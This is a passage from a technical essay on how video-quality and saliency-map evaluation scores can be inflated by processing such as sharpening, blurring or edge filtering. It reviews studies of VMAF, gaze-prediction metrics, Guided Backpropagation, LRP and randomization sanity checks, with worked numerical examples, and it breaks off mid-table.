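In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021), Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues tested how far ordinary processing could raise the score. They collected 618 videos and applied sharpening, several kinds of contrast adjustment and tone mapping, which compresses a picture's range of brightness. A search program adjusted each method's settings to raise VMAF as much as possible. The most effective method, a local contrast adjustment called CLAHE, raised VMAF by a median of 50.2 per cent and a maximum of 218.8 per cent. Scores this high appear only when the tester switches off VMAF's usual cut-off at 100, but the gains were about as large on compressed video.

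Siniukov and colleagues then showed versions of six videos to 114 people, who chose the better-looking of two at a time. Processing had raised VMAF by 46 per cent on average, but people preferred the original in 58.3 per cent of direct comparisons with a processed version, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Sharpening combined with a brightness correction looked worst. One form of tone mapping ranked highest, which Siniukov and colleagues attributed to people choosing the more attractive picture. The picture usually looked worse when VMAF rose by more than 50.

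Netflix had already responded to reports of smaller gains. Its engineers wanted to compare codecs, the programs that compress and rebuild video, and a codec that sharpened its input could score higher without compressing any better. Li's memo introduces a version called VMAF NEG, for "no enhancement gain". VMAF NEG caps $g_i$ at 1 and limits the surviving detail in DLM to its original strength, so neither feature can exceed 1. The table gives Li's results for one frame of a test video, without the cut-off at 100.

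| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast-adjusted (histogram equalization) | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed in the ordinary way | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with an encoder setting that tunes for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The last two rows come from the same encoder, and the cap reverses their order. The cap does little harm in normal use. On two collections of compressed videos, NEG agreed with viewers' ratings as well as VMAF did, although its scores were typically 1 to 3 points lower. But NEG removes the credit for sharpening whether or not viewers like it.

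Preprocessing can also raise VMAF NEG despite the cap. When Siniukov and colleagues sharpened videos and corrected their brightness before compression, the score rose by 5.93 per cent on average and by up to 23.6 per cent. A likely reason is that compression reduces the gain below 1, so sharpening beforehand can partly restore it without reaching the cap.

Newer scores have similar weaknesses, including those that use neural networks to imitate human judgement. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, trained small networks to alter pictures before JPEG compression, one for each of four scores. The alterations raised VIF by up to 98 per cent and the neural scores LPIPS and DISTS by up to 36.8 and 34.5 per cent. They then showed 531 volunteers selected pairs of pictures, one altered and one unaltered. The altered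 picture scored higher on VIF in 76.3 per cent of cases, but the volunteers ranked it first in 1.3 per cent. For LPIPS the figures were 90.0 and 32.2 per cent. The older scores PSNR and SSIM best exposed the manipulation, because they fell as the target score rose, but Siniukov and colleagues think they agree too weakly with viewers to serve as quality measures themselves.

Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, showed that training a system directly on such a score can badly damage its output. They continued training the decoders of three neural image codecs, the half that rebuilds the picture, with VMAF NEG as the only measure of quality. In one codec, NEG rose from 79.78 to 85.10 while PSNR fell from 31.55 to 13.86 dB, meaning the typical pixel error grew from about 7 brightness levels to about 52. Horizontal lines covered the pictures.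 Most of the damage came from the last few blocks of the decoder, the part closest to an ordinary post-processing filter. Retraining only the final block, which has about 10,000 of the decoder's parameters, raised NEG to 81.85 and lowered PSNR to 23.49 dB.

Their remedy was to train on several scores at once. When a second codec's decoder trained on NEG alone, the codec gained 3.28 points, but PSNR dropped by nearly 11 dB. With 80 per cent of the weight on squared error, 10 per cent on a multi-scale version of SSIM and 10 per cent on NEG, the gain was 0.85 points and PSNR did not fall. Requiring the picture to stay close to its reference as well removed about three quarters of the original gain.

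Netflix released a new version of the score in June 2026. In *VMAF v1*, Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) added the measure of impairments that the first version had left out, because the old score could miss visible faults such as blockiness. The no-enhancement-gain mode is now on by default, according to thenote.app's summary of the announcement, also titled *VMAF v1*. Developers still tune for the score. The widely used open-source encoder SVT-AV1 now has a setting that sharpens video before encoding, as StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation* reports. The encoder doesn't need to compute VMAF because its developers already know what kind of picture scores well.

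### Human drawings and gaze as the reference

A researcher who scores an explanation map against a human drawing uses the drawing as a video engineer uses the original film. Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot (2022) explicitly borrow the engineers' terms in *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI*. They call comparison with human judgement or gaze "reference-based", and removal and stability scores "no-reference". Most reference-based scores for explanations are plausibility scores, because the reference comes from people.

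Two common ones need only an outline $A$ of the region that people consider important. The pointing game counts how often the map's highest value falls inside the outline. Intersection over union, or IoU, first turns the map into a region $B$ by keeping the pixels above a threshold, and then divides the area that the two regions share by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B\cap A|}{|B\cup A|}$$

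Zhang and colleagues use both scores in Saliency-Bench to measure agreement with people, which they keep separate from faithfulness. Not all of their reference outlines record a person's explanation. For three of the eight collections (pets, actions and everyday objects), they use the outline of the subject instead. For X-ray images of luggage, they use boxes that security inspectors drew around prohibited items.

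Mean IoU and the pointing game can rank the same methods differently. On photographs of natural and urban scenes, with a ResNet-18 network, Integrated Gradients has a mean IoU of 0.54 and Grad-CAM 0.37. Grad-CAM scores higher in the pointing game, with 0.48 against 0.28.

Other scores use a gaze map. An eye tracker records where people's eyes rest on a picture, and the tester places a smooth bump on each spot, about as wide as the area that the eye sees sharply. Pearson correlation then measures how closely the explanation map $e$ follows the gaze map $r$ from pixel to pixel:

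$$\mathrm{CC}(e,r)=\frac{\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

The bars denote means. SIM, short for similarity, rescales both maps so that each adds up to 1 and then adds the smaller of the two values at every pixel:

$$\mathrm{SIM}(e,r)=\sum_i \min(e_i,r_i)$$

Both scores are 1 for a perfect match. SIM is 0 if the maps do not overlap, while the correlation is near 0 for unrelated maps and can be negative.

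Different processing steps affect different scores. The pointing game depends only on where the map's maximum is, so rescaling the map or squaring its positive values doesn't change the score. Correlation stays the same if the map is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, but squaring changes it. Both squaring and shifting change SIM, and any of these steps can change IoU with a fixed threshold. Blurring can change all four scores.

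### How a blur raises the score of a wrong map

Suppose the picture is a row of five pixels and the smooth reference is [0, 1, 2, 1, 0]. One explanation map has a single spike in the right place, [0, 0, 1, 0, 0]. Another has its spike one pixel too far left, [0, 1, 0, 0, 0]. A blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, counting anything beyond the edge as zero. For IoU, the human outline encloses the middle three pixels, and the map's region is every pixel above zero.

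| Map | Correlation | SIM | IoU | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct spike | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Hit |
| Correct spike, blurred | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Hit |
| Misplaced spike | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.33 | Hit |
| Misplaced spike, blurred | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Hit |
| The same value everywhere | Undefined | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |

The blurred correct spike is [0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0], exactly a quarter of the reference, so its correlation with the reference is 1. The misplaced spike's correlation also rises, by 0.15, about three quarters of the 0.20 that the correct spike gains. With the misplaced spike as the control map, the difference $D$ between the two gains is only 0.05. The blur raised both scores because the reference is smooth, not because it removed noise, since neither spike contained any.

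The formula for correlation shows how this happens. Blurring the correct spike lowers the numerator from 1.2 to 0.7, a loss of 42 per cent, because some of the spike moves to pixels where the reference is lower. But blurring also flattens the map, which shrinks the map's factor in the denominator by 53 per cent, so the correlation rises. For the misplaced spike, the numerator doesn't change, because the blur gains as much on one side as it loses on the other, and the whole increase comes from the flatter map. If the reference had been a sharp spike, the same blur would have lowered the correct map's correlation from 1.00 to 0.80.

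SIM and IoU also score a map with the same value everywhere higher than the sharp, correct spike, although that map contains no information about the network or even the picture. SIM gives the blurred misplaced spike the same score as the unblurred correct spike. Blurring doesn't change the pointing game's scores here, but both spikes get the same score because both fall inside the outline.

A real gradient map also contains noise, so part of its gain in score from blurring may be genuine. Only a control map with similar texture can help separate that part from the gain that comes from resembling a smooth reference.

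### Evidence from gaze prediction

Researchers who predict where people will look in a picture use the same scores and have studied how blurring affects them. Their maps are also called saliency maps, but they describe human viewers and do not explain a network.

In *DeepRare*, Kong, Mancas and colleagues (2021) built a predictor of where people look. It highlights whatever is rare in a picture, as measured inside a network trained on other tasks. They tested it on two collections of photographs with eye-tracking data, OSIE and MIT1003. On OSIE, the raw map had a correlation of 0.54 with people's gaze. Smoothing the map raised this to 0.57, and squaring the smoothed map raised it to 0.59. On MIT1003, the same steps raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.48 and then to 0.51. Higher powers gave worse results, so they kept the square.

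They also tried the predictor with and without a component that detects faces, which adds real content to the prediction because faces attract the eye. In these comparisons, the component raised the correlation by 0.01, while smoothing and squaring raised it by 0.05 on OSIE and 0.08 on MIT1003. If these gains measured information about human attention, the filter would have added several times as much as face detection.

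Kong and colleagues explain that eye-tracking maps are fuzzy, so a fuzzy prediction correlates better with them. This is acceptable for their purpose, because they want to predict the gaze map, and a prediction that matches its fuzziness is more accurate. The same gain for an explanation map wouldn't mean that the map described the network any better.

Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, examined eight scores on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people for two seconds. As is common, they blurred each point where a viewer's eye rested, using a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 35 pixels. In a test with artificial maps, even a correctly positioned prediction reached the maximum SIM score only when its width exactly matched the reference's, and SIM fell faster at other widths than the other scores did. They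 note that a researcher can raise a predictor's score by tuning its blur on similar pictures.

The position of the highlights also affects the scores. People tend to look at the middle of a picture, partly because photographers put the subject there. Bylinskii and colleagues therefore scored some very simple maps, including a smooth bump in the centre that is the same for every photograph. In the table, AUC is the chance that the map gives a higher value to a spot where people looked than to a randomly chosen one. Shuffled AUC replaces the randomly chosen spot with one where people looked in another photograph.

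| Map | SIM | Correlation | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit with unlimited viewers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gaze of one real viewer | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Bump in the centre | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Gaze map from another photograph | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same value everywhere | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The central bump scores higher on SIM than the map of a real person who looked at the picture. The person's map consists of a few small bumps and misses places where others looked, and such gaps lower SIM sharply. Even on AUC, which squaring and rescaling don't change, the person and the bump differ by only 0.02. A blank map gets a SIM of 0.33, so that score is not evidence of partial agreement.

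The gaze map from another photograph is a particularly good control because it has the same blur, range of values and tendency towards the centre as the real reference. Its correlation with the real reference is 0.20 and its AUC is 0.68, so scores at that level are not evidence that a prediction depends on the picture. The same problem affects explanation maps when the reference is the outline of an object that is usually in the middle of the frame.

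Shuffled AUC removes the advantage of central maps, as the table shows, but it also penalizes predictors for including viewers' real tendency to look at the center. Information gain measures how much better a map predicts the viewers' gaze than the central bump does, so the bump scores 0 by construction. The real viewer's map scores −8.49 bits per resting point because it assigns almost no probability to looking anywhere else. Adding a small value to every pixel would reduce that penalty, so this score also depends on a detail of processing.

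Bylinskii and colleagues found that the same predictor came out best on different scores much more often after researchers had tuned the predictors for blur, center bias and range of values. Much of the earlier disagreement had therefore come from differences in these properties. The MIT Saliency Benchmark, which they maintain, provides a separate set of photographs so that everyone can do this tuning. Gaze researchers have since derived a separate map for each score from a single prediction.

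### Where the comparison with video breaks down

When VMAF scores a compressed film, the reference is the original, which is by definition what the compressed picture should look like. VMAF may measure the distance badly, but the reference is not in doubt, and a copy with no errors is a perfect result. A human outline doesn't define a correct explanation in this way, because it shows what people consider important and not what the network used. A program could submit the outline itself as the explanation and get an IoU of 1, yet $I(M;E\mid x)$ would be zero because the program never used the network.

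Zhukov and colleagues defend the use of gaze by arguing that neural networks are biologically inspired and are supposed to imitate the brain in making decisions. They conclude that if a network classifies a picture correctly, a good explanation should highlight what attracted human attention. The husky classifier is a counterexample because it relied on the snow, not the animal a viewer would look at, when it correctly labelled a wolf. A correct classification is therefore not enough to justify using human attention as a reference for the network's reasons.

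Their gaze data also come from people who viewed the pictures freely instead of classifying them, and who moved a mouse to sharpen the parts that interested them. Zhukov and colleagues argue that viewers soon turn to meaningful objects anyway, which is reasonable but concerns people, not the network. They also report that a stability score agrees with the gaze-based scores under several kinds of image damage, and they propose using it when no gaze data exist. But if gaze measures plausibility, that agreement supports the stability score only as a substitute measure of plausibility.

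Video engineers can also catch a misleading score independently, by asking people which pictures look better. Siniukov and colleagues did this and found that large gains in VMAF brought little or no improvement. The test works because VMAF is meant to predict viewers' opinions. Asking people which of two maps they prefer cannot check an explanation score in the same way, because their preference only measures plausibility again.

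In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained networks to detect seven conditions in chest X-rays. In addition to the usual penalty for wrong answers, they penalized the networks when the Grad-CAM map did not concentrate inside boxes drawn by radiologists. Agreement with the boxes improved while accuracy stayed about the same. They call this better "spatial faithfulness", but in the terms used for explanations of models, it is better plausibility. They also say that the boxes are coarse, often include a good deal of normal tissue and may leave out part of the disease.

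Their method is not a cosmetic change as defined here, because it retrains the network rather than processing a finished map. The network may have learned to rely more on the diseased tissue, which would be valuable. But it may instead have learned to produce a Grad-CAM map in the right place while its answer still depends on something else. Overlap with the boxes would improve in either case.

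## Edge detectors and other maps made without the model

A map can also highlight the right object even if no network was used to make it. An edge detector, a standard image filter, turns a photograph of a husky into a drawing of its outline, ears and muzzle. Many people would accept that drawing as an explanation of a model's answer "husky".

### The Sobel filter

The Sobel filter estimates how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. It takes the 3 by 3 block of pixels around that pixel, multiplies it element by element with each of two fixed grids, and adds up the products:

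$$K_x=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad K_y=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2&-1\\0&0&0\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first grid gives the change from left to right, $g_x$, and the second gives the change from top to bottom, $g_y$. The strength of the edge is $\sqrt{g_x^2+g_y^2}$.

Suppose the left and middle columns of the block have brightness 10 and the right column has 90. Then $g_x = 80 + 2\cdot 80 + 80 = 320$ and $g_y = 0$, so the edge strength is 320. If all nine pixels have the same brightness, both sums are zero, so a plain wall disappears from the result except at its border. The Laplace filter, another common edge detector, adds the brightness of the four direct neighbours and subtracts four times that of the centre pixel, which gives 80 for the same block.

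Objects usually differ from their background in brightness, so strong edges appear along their outlines. A reader who already knows that the answer was "husky" recognises the husky in the edge map and concludes that the network relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this is confirmation bias. They compared edge maps of three photographs with explanation maps from a trained classifier, and found that Guided Backpropagation and its variants looked most like the edge maps. When they blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the explanation maps again, those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed.

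That result could mean that the methods copy edges from the photograph, or that the network bases its answer on edges. Looking at the maps isn't enough to tell which, but working through how the methods compute them helps.

### Multiplying the image by noise

The simplest way to introduce an image's structure into a map is to multiply by the image, as gradient times input does. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by two independent sets of random numbers in place of the gradient and compared the products. The image's structure dominated both, especially when much of the image was black.

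A short calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels is white (1), the rest are black (0), and the random numbers lie evenly between −1 and 1. The correlation between the absolute values of the two products is then

$$\frac{3(1-p)}{4-3p}$$

When a fifth of the pixels are white, as in a picture of a handwritten digit, the correlation is 0.71, even though the two sets of random numbers are unrelated. When brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation is 0.43. If the signs are kept, the correlation is zero in both cases.

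The same thing happens with real gradients. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a gradient-times-input map for a network fitted to randomized data, and a handwritten 3 is still visible in it.

### Edges from a random filter

Edges can also appear in a plain gradient map, which nobody has multiplied by the image. Adebayo and colleagues derive this for a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

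$$S(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big)$$

Here $(w*x)_{ij}$ is the filter's output at position $(i,j)$. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where that output is positive and 0 elsewhere. Each pixel affects nine outputs, the one at its own position and those at the eight positions around it. A ReLU passes on a small change only where $a$ is 1, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1}a_{i+p,\,j+q}\;w_{pq}$$

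The image affects this gradient only through nine on-off values. In an area of even brightness, all nine are the same, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, some of them may differ, which changes the gradient.

A single row of pixels can illustrate this. Suppose an untrained filter has weight 0.9 for the left neighbour, −0.2 for the pixel itself and −0.5 for the right neighbour, and the row continues unchanged at both ends.

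| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.8 | −2.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ReLU | on | on | on | off | off | on | on | on |
| Gradient | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The gradient is largest in magnitude around the step in brightness, although nobody trained the filter to find edges. A much fainter step, from 1 to 1.5, would give exactly the same gradients. But an edge appears only if the filter's output changes sign, so the map would show nothing at a step down from 5 to 1, which would leave every ReLU on.

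Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may hold in deeper networks, but this need not be true of the plain gradient. In their small network, every filter output adds to the total. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) study a random network with many filters, where the next layer gives the filter outputs random weights, half of them negative. They prove that the positive and negative contributions then largely cancel, leaving a gradient map close to pure noise.

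### How Guided Backpropagation rebuilds the photograph

Guided Backpropagation prevents this cancellation by throwing away negative signals on the way down. To see what remains, take one small patch $y$ of the photograph. Each filter that responds to the patch sends its own weights back to it. If the weights are random, with a normal distribution of standard deviation $c$, the filters that respond are those that point at least slightly in the direction of $y$. Their components in all other directions are positive as often as negative, so they average out:

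$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\,\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The average is a rescaled copy of the patch. Adding up the copies of all the overlapping patches reconstructs the photograph, whichever class the map is supposed to explain. The reconstruction isn't perfect, because dividing by $\lVert y\rVert$ evens out differences in strength between patches.

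Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1 if each filter covers 3 by 3 colour pixels. In their experiment, 256 larger random filters were enough to produce a recognisable cat, while the plain gradient gave noise. This requires small filters. In a random network whose 4,096 hidden units each connected to every pixel, Guided Backpropagation also gave noise. Even 70,000 such units, on a smaller image, produced a worse picture than 64 small filters.

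Training changes the result because the first layer of a trained image network responds mainly to edges. Patches without edges tend to drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. They compared Guided Backpropagation maps from VGG-16, a trained photo classifier, with the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel the value of its left neighbour. The two looked alike at first glance, but Guided Backpropagation had removed some background that the edge detector kept.

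The trained convolutional layers therefore affect the map, but the layers that turn their output into an answer have almost no effect. When Nie and colleagues left those final layers random, the map looked nearly the same as in the fully trained network. They also made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. It is hard to see how a map could explain the answer "panda" if it stays nearly the same when the answer is "busby".

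### Why later layers lose their influence

Other methods that modify the backward pass are also insensitive to the final layers, but for a different reason. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the pixels. In one widely used version, the $z^+$ rule, a unit passes its share only to inputs that raised its value, in proportion to how much each one raised it, so no share is negative.

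Each layer then acts as a matrix of non-negative numbers, and the map is the product of these matrices applied to the class score. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that under mild conditions such a product approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose output has the same direction whatever goes in. Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix:

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

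The explanation for "wolf" starts at the top as (1, 0) and the one for "husky" as (0, 1). One layer down they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). After five layers both are (0.57, 0.43) to two decimal places. The class can still change the overall size of the numbers, but rescaling the map removes that difference. Gradients don't converge like this, because their matrices also contain negative numbers.

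Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 photographs. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class using SSIM, which equals 1 when the maps are identical. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. DeepLIFT also modifies the backward pass, but it avoided the problem because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues switched off that interaction, DeepLIFT's maps converged too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause. Their theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, whose extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear, but the analysis by Nie and colleagues does.

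### Does looking like an edge map mean explaining nothing?

An explanation map can look like an edge map and still contain information about the network, even though an edge map contains none. Suppose a network tells squares from triangles by their outlines. The correct explanation map then shows the outline, and the Sobel filter produces almost the same picture by coincidence.

It is less clear whether photo classifiers work like this. Their first layers detect edges, but Sixt and colleagues cite earlier research in which such networks relied more on texture than on shape. The networks classified a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin as "elephant". A map that traced the cat's outline would probably misrepresent that decision.

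A better test is to change the network. If a second network tells squares from triangles by a coloured dot added in the corner, a faithful map moves to the dot, while the Sobel map stays the same. Guided Backpropagation maps do respond to some changes in the network, including changes to its early layers. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps stayed the same however much of the network they randomized, but Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in that study's code had kept the maps identical when early layers were randomized. The maps therefore carry some information about the network, but very little about why it chose one class over another.

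The map also has to change in a way that matches what the network relies on. A program that seeded a random number generator with a network's weights would draw a different pattern of dots for every network without explaining any of them.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this directly. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. Networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92 per cent of the time on similar photographs, but 79 per cent of the time when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

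Clark and colleagues then measured how much importance each map gave to the watermarked area, relative to the whole picture. When the watermark was present, pixels there received about twice the average importance, whichever version the network had trained on. The table shows how much of the variation came from whether the test picture had the watermark, and how much came from whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training or had appeared equally on both animals. For the last column, they reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had the high numbers, and retrained the networks.

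| Map | Explained by watermark in picture | Explained by its role in training | Effect of watermark on importance, colours reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | Higher |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | Lower, or no clear change |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | Lower |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | Lower |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | Higher |
| Laplace filter | 39% | 0% | Higher |
| The picture itself | 51% | 0% | Lower |

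Deconvolution (an older relative of Guided Backpropagation) and LRP-αβ behave like the edge detector. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε behave more like the picture itself. Multiplication by the input is a likely reason, since LRP-ε is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without constant terms. Reversing the colours changes which pixels have large values, so an edge detector alone would have been the wrong comparison for those two methods.

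Clark and colleagues conclude that the importance values depend on the appearance of the picture, not on what the network has learned. Two details weaken this conclusion somewhat. They took absolute values of all the maps, which hides whether the watermark counted for "dog" or against it. Also, the networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test pictures had them, so some of the importance given to the watermark there may be faithful. But neither detail accounts for the 2 or 3 per cent, because the first group of networks relied heavily on the watermark and the size of the importance values barely reflected it.

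### What an edge baseline adds to a benchmark

Including an edge map in a results table shows how high a score someone can get from the picture alone. Suppose an explanation method scores 0.60, random noise 0.20 and a Sobel map 0.58. The method beats noise by 0.40 but the Sobel map by only 0.02. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark with known correct answers, includes Sobel and Laplace maps among four baselines made without the model. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023), a benchmark of brain scans, adds maps from an untrained network. Edge maps also serve as controls in removal scores.

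Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, used the *XAI-TRIS* pictures to test PatternLocal, a method that corrects LIME and similar explanations using the training data. Each picture contains simple block shapes in noise, and a correct map highlights the shapes. In the version with shifted and rotated shapes and smooth noise, PatternLocal did much better than the other explanation methods but no better than the Sobel and Laplace filters, and sometimes worse. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute the filters' strong results to the shapes' sharp borders. On brain scans with artificial lesions that lacked clear edges, the filters failed in the examples shown, while PatternLocal's highlights lay closer to the lesions.

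The edge baseline revealed a weakness in the test pictures as much as in the methods. It can also be too easy to beat. In *XRAI* (2019), an edge map selected many unrelated areas when the photograph contained more than a dog, so a method could beat the edge map just by finding the dog.

A method that scores below the edge map can still be informative. A raw gradient map can score badly because it is speckled, yet still change with the network's answer, which a Sobel map can't do.

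## Randomization tests and how display choices change their verdict

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the two randomization tests, one with random weights and one with shuffled labels. Researchers still use both, and *Unifying VXAI* includes the weight test among its measures of fidelity. But their results depend heavily on how the tester processes the maps before comparing them.

### How the tests work

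In the weight test, the tester first computes maps for a trained network. She then replaces the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with small random numbers and recomputes the maps. Next she randomizes the layer below as well, and continues down until the whole network is random. At each stage she measures how similar the new maps are to the originals. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained.

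They ran the weight test in 17 stages on Inception v3, a large photo classifier. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

The label test uses two networks with the same architecture. The tester trains one on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels, so that a 3 may be labelled a 7. She trains the second network until it gives the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of the training pictures. It can only do this by memorizing them, and on new pictures it does no better than guessing. She then compares the two networks' explanation maps. If the map of a CT scan is the same whether the network learned from true diagnoses or memorized random ones, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

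Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in four ways. Two use the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how the pixels rank by importance, once with the signs kept and once with absolute values. The third is SSIM, and the fourth compares histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarize the directions of local edges.

| Method | Weights randomized from the top down | Network trained on shuffled labels |
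|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected highlights |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Looked different, but still gave positive importance to most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed recognisable | Signs changed, but the object stayed recognisable |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Describing the failure as "no change" overstates it, because of a bug in their code that Sixt and colleagues later confirmed. Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM values were among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed.

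### Signs and black pixels

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input pass or fail randomization tests depending on whether the tester keeps the signs of the attributions. On Inception v3, the shape of a bird was still visible in both maps after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. When the same maps were compared with their signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

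Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already raised this problem in *A Note about*, where they defended their method, Integrated Gradients, against *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). That earlier paper had reported that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the weight test on a digit classifier, using a black image as the baseline and averaging over 50 pictures.

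| How they compared the Integrated Gradients maps | Rank correlation with the randomized network |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, without black pixels | About 0.4 |
| Signs kept, all pixels | 0 |

Black pixels explain the first row. Integrated Gradients gives a pixel an importance of exactly zero if it has the same value in the image and the baseline, whatever the network does. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical digit picture is black. In a ranking of absolute values, all these zeros tie for last place in both maps. If a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining values are unrelated, the rank correlation is

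$$\frac{3z}{3z+(1-z)^2}$$

This gives a correlation of 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. If the tester keeps the signs, the zeros fall in the middle of both rankings and add nothing to the correlation.

The 0.4 in the second row also comes from the image, because Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by the image. When Sundararajan and Taly replaced the gradients with unrelated random numbers, the products had an average correlation of 0.424. The trained and randomized networks' maps were therefore no more alike than two maps that share only the image.

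Stretching all maps to fill the same range of greys also hides changes in their sums. Because of completeness, the sum of an Integrated Gradients map follows the class score, and this sum approached zero as more layers became random.

These results show that Integrated Gradients depends on the weights, but they are weak evidence that it is faithful. Random weights tend to give each pixel's gradient a random sign, so the signed correlation would vanish for almost any method that multiplies the image by a gradient. Sundararajan and Taly say they have not shown the method to be trustworthy. The original criticism still applies to maps that show only absolute values, since a reader may be unable to tell them from maps made with a random network.

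### Why adding noise improves the result

To check their similarity measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with random noise. All four measures came out close to zero, with an SSIM of 0.0003. A high value therefore indicates real resemblance, but an explanation method could get an ideal result on the randomization test by producing new random noise every time.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved a general version of this for SSIM. Let $A$ and $B$ be the same patch of a map before and after randomization, with fixed means and a covariance that is not negative. The expected absolute value of SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

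$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

For maps on a scale from 0 to 1, $C_2$ is normally 0.0009. If both patches have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is 0.011, so unrelated noise gets an almost perfect result.

Partial noise also improves the score. Suppose a patch has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both maps, and the two versions have a correlation of 0.75. Adding independent noise to each map leaves the covariance in SSIM's numerator unchanged but increases the variances in its denominator. SSIM therefore falls, and lower values count as better in this test. The last column shows the same calculation for an edge map, which randomization doesn't change.

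| Standard deviation of added noise | SSIM, explanation map | SSIM, edge map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 1.00 |
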